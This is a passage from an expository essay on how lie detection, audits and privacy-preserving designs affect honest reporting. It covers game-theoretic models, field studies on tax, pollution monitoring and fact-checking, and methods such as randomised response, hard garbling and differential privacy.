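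The listener cannot solve this problem by choosing 0 after every flagged claim. A speaker at 0 could then safely claim 0.12. If the detector missed the lie, the listener would choose the speaker's ideal action, and if it caught the lie, the listener would choose 0, the same action as if the speaker had been honest. This lie stops being worthwhile, and full honesty becomes possible again, only when detection is certain.

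For biases up to 0.25, the range of detection probabilities below 1 that allow full honesty is

1/2 − √(1 − 16*b*²)/2 ≤ *q* ≤ 1/2 + √(1 − 4*b*²/(1 − 2*b*)²)/2.

A bias of 0.2 narrows the range to 20–87 percent. At 0.25, only a detection probability of 50 percent works, and for larger biases only certain detection does.

Vague claims remove the upper limit, whereas in Min and Ederer's model they make detection useless. If honest speakers say "at least 0.1" instead of "exactly 0.1", a speaker at 0.88 who says the same thing is telling the truth, so they cannot deliberately get caught in a lie.

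The honest equilibrium depends on how the listener responds to a lie. Nobody lies in this equilibrium, so the listener has no experience of who the liars are. If the listener assumed that someone caught claiming 0.5 was really at 0.38, and chose 0.38, the speaker would lose nothing by trying the lie. Detection makes full honesty possible here but does not guarantee it, because less informative equilibria also survive, including those with only two intervals.

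### Why the models disagree

Detection can also reduce lying without eliminating it. According to Min and Ederer, Wioletta Dziuda and Christian Salas found this in *Communication with Detectable Deceit* (2018), which models cheap talk between a speaker and a listener with no interests in common.

For example, suppose the truth is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the speaker always wants the listener's estimate to be as high as possible, and the detector catches half of all lies. In one equilibrium, speakers tell the truth when it is above 0.4 and claim something between 0.6 and 1 when it is below 0.4. The listener estimates 0.6 after an unflagged claim in that range and 0.2 after a flagged one. Lying therefore yields an average estimate of 0.4, so a speaker does better to be honest when the truth is 0.45. In equilibria of this kind, 46 percent of speakers lie when the detector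 catches a quarter of lies, 40 percent when it catches half, and 29 percent when it catches three-quarters.

The three models differ in several assumptions:

| | Min and Ederer | Balbuzanov | Dziuda and Salas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the speaker commit? | Yes, in the main model | No | No |
| Do interests overlap? | No | Partly | No |
| Equilibrium studied | The best one for the speaker | A fully honest one | The only informative one under their assumptions |
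| Effect of detection | More lying at first | Full honesty becomes possible | Less lying |

Commitment lets Min and Ederer's seller lie as often as the buyer will tolerate, but removing it would not by itself make the seller honest. When a machine can only be good or bad, the seller of a bad one makes no sale whether it tells the truth or is caught lying, so it loses nothing by lying. In the equilibrium that Min and Ederer study, a seller that cannot commit labels every machine "good" if the detector catches at least half of all lies.

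Speakers with middling values do have something to lose, because a listener who catches them lying may mistake them for the worst type. Balbuzanov's speakers have even more to lose, because an extreme response is far from what they want and honesty already gets them close to it.

Cheap talk with lie detection often has many equilibria, so it matters which one is studied. Balbuzanov asks whether an honest equilibrium exists, but its existence does not imply that speakers will settle on it. Dziuda and Salas restrict how the listener interprets unexpected messages until only one informative equilibrium remains, then describe how lying changes within it.

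### Missed lies and false alarms

Detectors that catch more lies usually raise more false alarms. In *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*, Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018) study how this trade-off affects honesty when the speaker always wants the listener to guess wrong. One of their examples is a company that places decoy computers, called honeypots, on its network. The company wants an attacker to mistake honeypots for real systems and real systems for honeypots. It can fake user activity on a honeypot, but the attacker may have software that detects the fakery.

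Suppose half the systems are honeypots and both kinds of mistake cost the attacker the same. Each detector below has a detection rate 60 percentage points above its false-alarm rate:

| Lies flagged | Honest messages flagged | Honest messages sent | Attacker's guesses that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10% | 25% | 75% |
| 80% | 20% | Anywhere from 20% to 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 30% | 75% | 75% |

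Pawlick and colleagues proved the general pattern for cases where both kinds of correct guess are worth the same and the equilibrium is unique. At least half of all messages are honest if the detector's miss rate for lies is lower than its false-alarm rate, and at most half are honest if it is higher.

A false alarm makes an honest message misleading. The detector that flags 90 percent of lies also flags 30 percent of honest messages. If the attacker trusted it completely, the company would mislead the attacker 30 percent of the time by being honest and only 10 percent of the time by lying. The attacker therefore has to ignore one alarm in six, which makes the detector less useful. This is why more honest messages do not give the attacker more accurate information, and why the detector with equal error rates is most useful to the attacker.

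Better detectors can help the deceiver. Suppose 30 percent of systems are honeypots. Without a useful detector, the attacker treats every system as real and is right 70 percent of the time. With the detector that flags 90 percent of lies, the attacker is right 75 percent of the time but mistakes a quarter of the real systems for honeypots. The company gains if it cares much more about protecting real systems than about luring attackers into decoys.

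The result applies only to speakers who benefit when others wrongly disbelieve them. Most sellers and taxpayers want others to believe them, so false alarms make honesty less rewarding for them. A false alarm that also brings a fine weakens deterrence, as the earlier condition for fines showed.

### When the lie itself is costly

Lying can burden the speaker even if nobody detects it. A manager who inflates profits must spend time altering the accounts, and many people simply dislike lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) adds this burden to Crawford and Sobel's model. The burden depends on the truth and the claim, not on how the listener responds, and it rises faster as the lie gets bigger.

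Suppose the bias is again 0.12 and a lie lowers the speaker's payoff by four times the square of its size. In equilibrium, a speaker at 0.5 claims about 0.53, and the listener subtracts 0.03 and correctly infers 0.5. The exaggeration deceives nobody, but the speaker would do worse by stopping. If this speaker claimed 0.5, the listener would infer 0.47, and the speaker would lose 0.0225. By exaggerating, the speaker loses 0.018, of which 0.0144 comes from the action being below the speaker's ideal and 0.0036 from the lie.

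Speakers near the top have little room to exaggerate. In this example, those above about 0.95 all claim to be at 1, so the listener cannot tell them apart. If the penalty for lying is only a quarter as large, a speaker at 0.5 claims to be at about 0.62, and everyone above roughly 0.83 claims to be at 1.

In Kartik's model, no finite lying cost produces full honesty, although higher costs bring the equilibrium closer to it. Balbuzanov's weak detector can produce full honesty because the listener learns of the lie and can respond to it, whereas a lying cost gives the listener no such signal. Kartik lists the risk of penalties after an audit as one possible source of lying costs, and Balbuzanov suggests that his own model explains where some of these costs come from.

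### How well people and algorithms detect lies

All these models assume a detector with known error rates. In *How private is private information*, Belot and van de Ven (2017) studied whether people can detect lies themselves in an economic game. If they can, private information is less private than standard theory assumes.

*Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which people detected lies no better than chance. The researchers asked 986 people to write one true and one false statement about their weekend plans, with a £2 bonus if a reader believed the false one. Other participants each judged one statement and earned £0.50 for a correct answer. They knew that half the statements were lies, but judged only 19 percent to be false.

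Some judges also had access to an algorithm based on BERT, an older language model from Google. One group saw its verdict automatically, and another could buy it for £0.05. The reported results imply these rates:

| | Lies judged false | True statements judged false | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 16% | 23% | 46% |
| Everyone sees the verdict | 37% | 24% | 56% |
| Verdict available for £0.05 | 33% | 31% | 51% |
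| Algorithm alone | 81% | 47% | 67% |

Following the algorithm would have raised a judge's expected bonus by about £0.10, twice the price of its verdict, but only 31 percent of judges bought the verdict. When the algorithm classified a statement as a lie, 85 percent of the judges who had bought the verdict made an accusation, compared with 40 percent of those who saw it automatically.

The buyers do not seem to have been much more suspicious already. In a further group, the researchers let judges request the verdict but then withheld it. Those who asked for it made accusations 28 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Judges were more likely to want the verdict if they thought the algorithm was better than the average person or than themselves, and less likely if they expected many false accusations.

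Showing the detector's verdict to everyone more than doubled the share of lies that judges caught, with hardly any increase in false accusations. Selling the verdict increased both the share of lies caught and false accusations. An accusation cost the writer money even if it was wrong, so the way people obtain a detector's advice can affect honest speakers as well as liars.

People may accuse so rarely for reasons other than poor judgment. Ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney (2016) argue that people openly judge others on their impressions of deceit when missing a lie would harm them more than showing distrust. A detector may therefore have little effect on listeners who suspect a lie but think that acting on the suspicion would do them too much harm.

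Von Schenk and colleagues told people when to lie, so their experiment does not show whether a detector would discourage lying. When people choose for themselves, the best liars may be the ones who lie. For *Deception Detection and the Role of Self-Selection*, Konrad, Lohse and Qari filmed participants in a tax experiment who could underreport at the risk of an audit and a fine. Students then made 9,240 judgments of the videos. They detected lies significantly less than half the time, and did even worse when the experiment gave poor liars more reason to be honest. A detector tested on assigned lies may therefore seem more accurate than it would be against people who choose to lie.

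Speakers can also choose lies that the detector is less likely to expose. *The Way People Lie in Markets* (2022) reports an experiment with repeated interactions in which participants who could build a reputation switched from lies that others could detect afterwards to lies they could plausibly deny.

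## What happened when false reports on tax, pollution and politics became easier to check

When a government makes a report easier to check, a taxpayer, factory or city may start to report accurately, or may mislead in some way that the new check does not cover. To tell which has happened, researchers have to compare the reports with a measure of the truth that the reporter cannot influence. Only some field studies have had such a measure.

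### Income that someone else reports

In many countries, employers tell the tax office what they pay each worker, which economists call *third-party reporting*. If a worker understates their wage, the tax office can find the lie by comparing the worker's figure with the employer's. But a self-employed plumber's cash receipts may appear only in the plumber's own accounts.

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, studied tax evasion in Denmark using a representative sample of more than 40,000 people who had filed income tax returns. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and found almost no evasion on income that third parties had reported, but substantial evasion on income that people reported themselves. The following year, the authority sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves. The letters and the earlier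 audits led people to declare more self-reported income but had no effect on income that third parties reported.

The researchers randomised the audits and the letters, but not which income had an independent record. People who want to evade tax may choose self-employment, so the difference in evasion between the two kinds of income could partly reflect who earns them. The letters are better evidence, because they changed only the figures that people could falsify without contradicting an independent record. The audits may also have missed income that left no trace, in which case evasion on self-reported income was higher than they showed.

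An accurate wage report reveals little about the filer's honesty, because someone who would never cheat and someone who cannot get away with it will report the same wage. The employer's record can also be false. Like raters, an employer and a worker can collude, in their case by agreeing on cash payments.

### Auditors whom the factories do not pay

Where no independent record exists, a regulator can have someone take measurements, but that person needs a reason to report them truthfully. Since 1996, highly polluting factories in Gujarat, India, have had to submit a yearly report by an outside auditor, who visits three times and measures emissions. The factory chose and paid the auditor. The regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports, but lenient auditors were more likely to be hired again. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile factory,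 the most common type of factory, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator on 473 factories. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
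- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Technical staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the same colleges also repeated readings at a sample of factories under the old system, without telling the auditors that this might happen. The estimates imply these shares of readings within the legal limit:

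| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| According to the repeated readings | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Difference, in percentage points | 28.8 | 5.4 |

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported many readings as just below the limit. For airborne particles, 73 percent of their readings fell between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent when the measurements were repeated. A narrow pass probably attracted less attention than a very low reading. Auditors also reported some factories as much dirtier than they were, perhaps because inventing a pass was cheaper than measuring and documenting a good result.

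Factories knew in advance when an auditor would come, so they could have run their filters or cut production that day. Some of the difference under the old system may reflect cleaner air on audit days instead of false figures. But the auditors' readings cluster just below the limit and the repeated readings do not, which is hard to explain unless auditors invented numbers.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new one. This suggests that the new system did not work just by attracting more honest auditors. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's readings with the repeat readings, the estimated effect was in the same direction but too imprecise to rule out chance.

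Higher pay alone is also an unlikely explanation. An auditor who started taking all the measurements spent about 26,000 rupees more per audit, but the new fee was only 21,000 rupees above the old average. When pay began to depend on accuracy, reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), which suggests that this change had an effect of its own. However, the researchers introduced it for all the factories in the new system at the same time, so this evidence is not experimental. They could not separate the effects of the other changes, and they argue that the changes depend on one another. For instance, without repeated readings, a factory could pay its assigned auditor on the side.

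The factories also polluted less under the new system. A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than under the old system, mainly because of cleaner waste water. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories under the old system, and falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the highest readings. The dirtiest factories seem to have improved most, probably because the regulator reserves its harshest penalties for them.

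Over the two years, the share of readings that auditors reported as within the limit was 15 percentage points lower under the new system, because the reports had become more truthful. A regulator that looked only at those reports would have concluded that the reform had failed. Most of the improvement was at factories that remained above the limit, so the true share of readings within it rose by less than 3 points, which could be chance.

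### Automatic readings and the people who look after the machines

In China, city officials' careers depended partly on meeting pollution targets, and the cities collected the readings themselves. *Effortless Perfection* (Ghanem and Zhang, 2013) examined daily reports from 2001 to 2010. About half the cities reported suspicious levels of PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) around the cutoff for an officially clean "blue-sky day". These reports tended to come on days when manipulation was hardest to detect.

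The central government later required cities to send it their readings automatically and in real time. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) compared readings from just before and after the change at 654 monitoring stations in 123 cities. Reported PM10 rose by 35 percent immediately and stayed higher. The stations still measured PM10 with the same equipment, but the new system could flag a reading that conflicted with those of nearby stations.

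Reported pollution rose by 35 micrograms per cubic metre when monitoring was automated. The average after automation was 99.5, so the earlier reports had apparently left out about a third of the pollution. Greenstone and colleagues found no jump in satellite measurements of haze, which suggests that the air had not become dirtier. Satellites measure particles and gases through the whole depth of the atmosphere, so they are only a rough check on ground-level readings.

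Half of the cities in the first wave automated before their deadline. Officials might have chosen a season when the air was getting cleaner in order to hide the change, but this would make the measured jump too small. In separate estimates for 74 cities, 33 showed statistically significant underreporting, and in 12 of these it exceeded 75 micrograms. Poorer and more polluted cities tended to underreport more. Online searches for face masks and air filters rose after automation, so people may have protected themselves too little while the reports were false. However, the government was also publicising air pollution more at the time, which could also have contributed to the rise.

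The jump shows that the old figures were too low, but not how officials had lowered them. Some may have made up numbers, while others may have left out the dirtiest hours. The new system made it harder to leave hours out because it required at least 20 hours of readings for a daily average, up from 12. Automation removed officials from much of the reporting, so more accurate figures do not show that the officials had become more honest.

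Officials could still interfere with the monitors, often by spraying water near the sensors. In Xi'an, officials stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers. In 2016 the central government therefore handed control of nearly all of its roughly 1,500 stations to six private firms. As in Gujarat, an outside authority chose and paid those who did the monitoring. But each firm also sold equipment and services, and cities could still buy from the firm that ran their stations.

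Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that the reform made a city 16.6 percentage points more likely to give a contract to the firm monitoring its pollution, from a base of 12.5 percent. The increase came from cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion. After such a contract, reported pollution at the firm's stations fell, but satellite measurements did not change. These contracts could serve as the kind of side payment that repeated readings made riskier in Gujarat.

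The cities also took fewer enforcement actions over air pollution against companies within 15 kilometres of a station, compared with those farther away. Enforcement over noise and water pollution showed no such change. In the cities that gave these contracts, collusion undid 65 to 130 percent of any improvement from the reform, by a rough calculation.

Cities chose when to sign the contracts, so the comparison is not a randomised experiment. Fisman and colleagues argue that this probably makes the estimated effect too small, because a firm might lower its readings before a contract in the hope of winning one. The satellite data are less precise than the ground readings, but cities and monitoring firms cannot easily influence them. Without the satellite data, the falling ground readings would have looked like cleaner air.

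### Firms that correct one figure and change another

A check on one number may lead people to falsify another. Company tax usually depends on profit, which is revenue minus costs. A tax office can estimate a firm's revenue by adding up what its business customers report buying from it, but the office's records rarely cover all the firm's costs.

In *Dodging the Taxman* (2017), Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal studied the first large-scale use of such records in Ecuador. In 2011 and 2012, the tax office e-mailed firms almost 8,000 notices about their returns for 2008 to 2010. The office told each firm that it had declared less revenue than the records showed and asked it to file a corrected return.

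Most firms did not respond. The share that filed a new return was 19 percent for 2008, 11 percent for 2009 and 16 percent for 2010. Some notices never arrived. The tax office also had little power to make firms respond, because by law it could prosecute a firm for failing to do so only if it had delivered the notice in person, which was expensive. Firms could therefore often ignore the discrepancies it found without much risk.

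The firms that did respond revealed little more than the tax office already knew. The notices for 2009 and 2010 stated the revenue shown in the records, and 36 percent of the firms that filed a new return declared exactly that amount. Firms that raised their declared revenue added 93 cents for each dollar of the discrepancy, compared with 36 cents for 2008, when the notices gave no figure. The records cover only part of a firm's sales, so even firms that matched the official figure may have declared too little.

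For every dollar of revenue they added, firms also added 96 cents of costs. In one sample notice, a firm had declared $190,500 in revenue when the records showed $255,300. At the average rates, it would add about $60,000 of revenue and $58,000 of costs. Ecuadorian firms had to give 15 percent of their profits to employees and pay 25 percent tax on the rest, so it would owe about $500 more in tax. If it had declared the whole difference without adding costs, it would have owed nearly $14,000 more. Firms most often put the new costs under "Other Administrative Costs", which the tax office could hardly check without a full audit.

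Carrillo and colleagues explain this with a model in which the tax office is more likely to audit firms whose profits look low for their revenue. Suppose a firm has revenue of 100 and costs of 80, but wants to declare a profit of 5 instead of its true profit of 20. Declaring revenue of 100 and costs of 95 would look suspicious, so it does better to declare revenue of 5 and no costs, which makes it look like a tiny, very profitable firm. If the tax office then finds records of sales worth 60, the firm can declare revenue of 60 and costs of 55. Its declared profit is still 5, although it might raise this a little because an audit is now more likely.

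In this example, the firm's added costs could all be genuine. It really had 80 in costs and now declares 55 of them, so an inspector who checked every receipt would find nothing wrong. The declared profit is false because the firm still hides more revenue than costs. There is some evidence that real firms also understate their costs. In the full set of Ecuadorian returns for 2009 and 2010, 26 percent declared lower costs than third parties had reported.

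The added costs may have been honest corrections, since a firm that forgot some sales may also have forgotten the costs that went with them. But 28 percent of the firms that received a notice had declared no revenue, and more than half of the notices concerned discrepancies above $50,000. Forgetfulness also doesn't explain why firms corrected so much less when they didn't know the official figure. Declared profit hardly changed when firms corrected their revenue, but the study had no independent measure of their true costs, so it cannot show how much of the added cost was false.

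The tax office chose which firms to notify, so the study had no randomly selected comparison group. But firms that received no notice almost never corrected old returns, while notified firms responded soon after receiving one. The notices covered years that had already ended, so firms could change only what they declared. Carrillo and colleagues point to a similar shift in the Philippines, where a crackdown on one way of avoiding customs duty led importers to use another. Danish wage earners probably had less opportunity to switch methods, since most of their income was independently recorded.

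### Vague statements, partial truths and silence

Politicians can avoid a fact-check by making fewer claims that can be checked. Before the 2012 election, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler sent letters to randomly chosen state legislators in nine American states, warning that their reputations could suffer if fact-checkers caught them making questionable statements. In *The Effect of Fact-Checking on Elites* (2015), they report that these legislators were less likely to receive a negative rating from fact-checkers or to have their accuracy questioned in public. These results don't show whether the legislators became more honest or just vaguer or quieter.

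In *Fact-Checking Politicians* (2022), Andrea Mattozzi, Samuel Nocito and Francesco Sobbrio report a randomised trial in Italy. Politicians made fewer incorrect statements after a fact-checker publicly corrected them, but they may have turned to more ambiguous statements that are harder to verify. If so, they behaved like the seller in Min and Ederer's model who switches to vague labels.

Evasion may also appeal to people because it feels less dishonest than lying. Alempaki, Burdea and Read (2021), in *Deceptive Communication*, describe a manager who knows that the board has rejected an employee's promotion but wants the employee to stay. The manager could lie and say the board is considering the case favourably. They could instead claim not to know, change the subject, or say that "promotions will be discussed at the next board meeting", which is true of other people's promotions.

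Alempaki and colleagues distinguish four reasons why deceiving someone may feel bad. The speaker may dislike causing a false belief, saying something false, leading the other person into a harmful decision, or looking dishonest. A direct lie may involve all four. A speaker who tells a partial truth avoids saying something false, and may also avoid looking dishonest if the listener never finds out what the speaker knew.

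They tested this in three experiments with 3,615 participants in total. A sender knew that a hidden colour was blue but earned more if the receiver guessed red, while the receiver earned more by guessing correctly. Each sender could either tell the truth or use the one form of deception available to their group: a direct lie, a claim not to know, a partial truth or silence.

In the first experiment, receivers never learned what the sender had known. Senders deceived least often when their only alternative to the truth was a direct lie, and significantly more often when it was a partial truth or silence. Senders thought a direct lie was, if anything, more likely to work, so expected success does not explain the difference. In the second experiment, senders knew that the receiver would learn of their choice at the end, but they faced no fine. The differences between direct lies and the other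 two options became much smaller, and the one between lying and silence was no longer statistically significant. Senders were still more willing to use a partial truth than a direct lie.

These experiments show that some people who would not tell a direct lie are willing to deceive in another way. They do not show anyone switching from lies to evasions, because no sender could choose between the two. More direct evidence of switching comes from earlier studies that Alempaki and colleagues review, in which senders often stayed silent, claimed ignorance or sent vague messages instead of lying. On a television game show, many players who planned to betray their partner hinted that they would cooperate without saying so outright.

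The third experiment measured how receivers responded. Direct lies convinced them most often, followed by partial truths, while silence and claimed ignorance were less persuasive. The researchers combined these responses with the senders' choices from the first experiment and found that evasions could sometimes harm receivers more than direct lies, because more senders were willing to use them, even though they convinced fewer receivers. A check that catches only false statements could therefore leave receivers worse off if it makes partial truths more common.

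## When privacy and secrecy support honest reports

Some people lie because the truth would expose them to punishment, and closer scrutiny can make them lie more. Concealment can support or undermine honesty, depending on what is hidden. If the environment hides who made a report, or what is true of each individual, nobody can hold an honest answer against the person who gave it. Hiding when and how an inspector will check can also help, because liars cannot prepare. But lying is safe when the environment hides that a report is false, as when a plumber's cash sales leave no record. Some liars will often benefit from the same rules that protect honest speakers.

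### Answers that nobody can pin on the speaker

Suppose a researcher asks employees whether they have ever falsified an expense claim. Those who have may say "no" because they could lose their job for saying "yes". *Randomised response* gives them some protection. In the forced-answer version, each employee tosses a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the employee tosses again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth. The researcher never sees the results of the tosses.

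If 40 percent say "yes", the researcher can work out the true share. Of every 100 employees, about 50 answered at random, and about 25 of those said "yes". The other 15 "yes" answers came from the 50 who answered truthfully, so the true share is 15/50, or 30 percent. Bogomolny's *How to Ask an Embarrassing Question* gives the general formula for the true share, which is twice the difference between the share of "yes" answers and one quarter.

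Of the people who answer "yes," 44 percent have done nothing wrong, so the answer is no longer a confession. But a "no" still looks better, because only 12.5 percent of the people who give it have falsified a claim. Deniability therefore weakens the motive to lie without quite removing it. Someone who cares only about avoiding suspicion will say "no" whatever the coins show. The method can work with people who would rather be honest and need only partial protection.

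In *Randomized Response* (1965), Warner proposed the idea with a spinner instead of coins. The spinner points to group A with probability *p* and otherwise to group B, and respondents say only whether it points to their own group. At *p* = 0.75 this is statistically the same as the coin version. At *p* = 0.5 the answers reveal nothing, and at *p* = 1 the method becomes a direct question.

The protection makes the estimate less precise. If half the population belongs to group A and *p* is 0.75, the researcher needs about 400 respondents for a standard error of 5 percentage points, compared with 100 if everyone answered a direct question truthfully. A larger sample reduces random error but not the error that comes from lies. Warner considered a survey of 1,000 people in which 60 percent belong to group A and a tenth of them deny it when asked directly. If everyone answers honestly under the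 spinner method, its mean squared error at *p* = 0.7 is 60 percent smaller than the direct question's. At *p* = 0.6 it is 62 percent larger, but if both methods use 2,000 respondents, it is 16 percent smaller.

Trials of randomised response have given mixed results on whether it makes people more honest. It often produces more admissions than direct questions, but careless respondents can also admit to things they never did. In six studies where researchers knew the true answers, its results were more accurate than those from direct questions. But in an online survey of 6,505 people that compared answers about cheating in dice games with actual cheating, the forced-answer version did not reduce misreporting. In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023) cite evidence that many respondents ignore the instructions and give the least sensitive answer.

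Such refusals can destroy the protection. If everyone the coins tell to say "yes" says "no" instead, every remaining "yes" is a genuine admission. *Secure Survey Design in Organizations* (Chassang and Zehnder, 2024) shows that in theory randomised response is therefore no better than a direct question when people fear retaliation. In the paper's laboratory experiments, the method worked better than predicted, but behaviour moved closer to the prediction when participants could learn from others' experience. Randomised response may therefore suit a single survey of strangers better than a regular survey of colleagues who talk to one another.

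### Protecting informants from retaliation

An organisation that responds too readily to whistleblowers' complaints may receive none. Chassang and Padró i Miquel's *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* models an organisation, a manager who may misbehave and an employee who knows about it. The manager threatens to retaliate against the employee if the organisation intervenes. If the organisation intervenes only after a complaint, any intervention reveals that the employee spoke. An employee who believes the threat therefore stays silent, and the manager never has to carry it out.

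The remedy is to make the organisation's response a noisier signal of what the employee said. Boudreau and colleagues tested one way of doing this, called *hard garbling*, in telephone surveys of 2,245 workers at a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer. The survey recorded every harassment complaint, but also automatically recorded 2 in every 10 reports as complaints, whatever the worker said. This noise does not depend on workers' cooperation, as it would if they had to toss a coin to decide how to answer.

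Under hard garbling, a survey records every real complaint and also records complaints for some workers who made none. If it does this to 20 percent of those workers, and 5 percent of all workers intend to complain, 24 percent of the records will show a complaint, and only 21 percent of those complaints will be genuine. Suppose a harassed worker values speaking up at 2 and having a complaint recorded at 1. She thinks the record has a 50 percent chance of leaking, and the manager's retaliation would do her 10 units of harm if the record proved that she had complained. Under direct questioning, complaining is worth 3 − 5 = −2 to her, so she stays silent. If retaliation is proportional to the manager's certainty that she complained, hard garbling cuts the expected harm from 5 to about 1. Complaining is then worth about 2, and silence about 0. Silence also no longer guarantees her safety, since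 the survey may record a complaint anyway.

After removing the automatic complaints, Boudreau and colleagues found these reporting rates:

| | Direct questions | Hard garbling |
|---|---|---|
| Threatening behaviour | 9.9% | 13.5% |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 5.7% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 7.7% |

The second column combines several versions of the survey. Boudreau and colleagues estimate that hard garbling by itself raised reporting by 45, 290 and 271 percent respectively. Having a friendly conversation before the sensitive questions and not asking for the name of the worker's team each had only a weak effect.

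The researchers had no independent record of harassment, so they could not check whether the extra complaints were true. In a separate community survey, 20 percent of garment workers said they had witnessed physical harassment, but only 1 percent said they had experienced it. This gap suggests that direct questions miss many cases, but it does not prove it, because several people can witness the same incident. The researchers have planned a larger trial, *Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale*, to compare higher and lower rates of automatic complaints.

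An organisation can reduce the noise by fixing the number of automatic complaints in advance. If 5 percent of 1,000 workers intend to complain, giving each report a separate 20 percent chance of becoming an automatic complaint adds a typical error of 1.5 percentage points to the estimate. Choosing exactly 200 reports at random reduces that error to about 0.3 points. But a fixed number protects workers less. If a manager knows that a team of ten has exactly two automatic complaints and sees three on file, at least one must be genuine.

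Boudreau and colleagues assume in their model that nobody makes a false complaint. If someone does, hard garbling makes the complaint less damaging, because an organisation cannot reasonably dismiss a manager over a record that is probably automatic. Even if nobody in a team of seven workers complains, the survey will record at least one complaint 79 percent of the time. But garbling also protects the accuser. Even if an investigation clears the manager, it cannot show that the worker lied, because the software might have made the complaint.

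In Chassang and Zehnder's experiments, false accusations caused a small but persistent bias in the estimated effect of the survey design. An organisation could guard against them by acting only when two workers complain about the same manager, but this would leave many victims unprotected, because only 8 percent of the Bangladeshi teams with a reported victim of sexual harassment had a second. Milder responses, such as training the manager, do less harm when a complaint is false.

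### When one report barely changes the outcome

People also lie to influence a decision. *Differential privacy*, a computer-science standard for protecting personal data, limits this influence. A procedure is *ε*-differentially private if changing one person's report multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most *e*<sup>*ε*</sup>. A small *ε* means that outsiders can learn little about any individual from the result. The forced-answer survey meets the definition with *ε* = ln 3, or about 1.1, because changing a respondent's true answer at most triples the probability of any response they give.

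McSherry and Talwar pointed out in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (2007) that people with little effect on the outcome have little reason to lie. If a mechanism is *ε*-differentially private and an agent's payoff always lies between 0 and 1, a lie can multiply the agent's expected payoff by at most *e*<sup>*ε*</sup>. The gain is then at most *e*<sup>*ε*</sup> − 1, which is less than 2*ε* when *ε* is between 0 and 1. With *ε* = 0.01, no lie gains more than about 1 percent of the largest possible payoff. Pai and Roth note in *Privacy and Mechanism Design* (2013) that this guarantee needs no payments and limits collusion, since a group of *k* people can gain at most about *k* times as much as one person.

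For example, a software seller wants to charge either $10 or $20 and asks 1,001 people what they would pay. Of these, 501 would pay up to $25 and the rest up to $10. The higher price would bring in $10,020 and the lower one $10,010, so the seller chooses $20. If one of the 501 claims they would pay only $10, the higher price appears to bring in $10,000, so the seller switches to $10 and the buyer who lied saves $10.

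McSherry and Talwar's *exponential mechanism* instead draws the price at random, with higher-revenue prices more likely to be chosen. In this example, the probability of each price is proportional to exp(*εR*/40), where *R* is its revenue in dollars. With *ε* = 0.1, the seller charges $20 with probability 50.6 percent if everyone is honest and 49.4 percent if one keen buyer lies. The lie now gains the buyer only about 12 cents on average. The randomness costs the seller little when one price is clearly better. If 700 people would pay $25, the mechanism picks the lower price only about once in 21,000 draws.

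But 12 cents is still a gain. Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2010), in *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, object that a mechanism of this kind makes every report nearly optimal, so honesty may have no advantage. Lying can even be the best strategy whatever the others do. In the software example, a buyer who understates their value always makes the lower price a little more likely, and can still buy at either price. If all 700 keen buyers followed this tiny incentive, the seller would charge $10 and earn $10,010 instead of $14,000.

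Pai and Roth suggest making reports binding. A keen buyer who claims to be willing to pay only $10 then cannot buy at $20, and risks missing a purchase worth $5 more than its price. In the example with 501 keen buyers, a keen buyer gains $9.94 on average by reporting honestly and $7.59 by lying. The random choice of price keeps the benefit of lying small enough that the loss from being bound by a false report outweighs it.

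Nissim and colleagues apply a similar idea more generally. Suppose a government can fund two of three training programmes and wants to choose the pair that people value most. If everyone may attend whichever funded programme they prefer, some will rank their second choice last to improve the chances of their first. The government usually draws the pair with the exponential mechanism, but occasionally it picks a pair completely at random and assigns each person to the programme they ranked higher. Anyone who gave a false ranking may end up in the one they like less.

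Let *q* be the probability of this random draw. If people value their three choices at 1, 2 and 3, honesty is best whenever *q* is at least 18*ε*. With *ε* = 0.005, this threshold is 9 percent. The theoretical guarantee is strong only for large populations. On a scale from 0 to 1, it puts average satisfaction within 0.18 of the best possible for 100,000 people and within 0.06 for a million.

### Proving a claim without revealing the data

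Sometimes an agent is willing to let others check one fact but wants to keep the rest private. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced *zero-knowledge proofs* for this purpose in 1985. Such a proof convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else.

A factory might want to show that it emitted no more than 1,000 tonnes of a pollutant in a year without revealing its monthly figures, which would tell competitors how much it produced. One way to do this has three steps:

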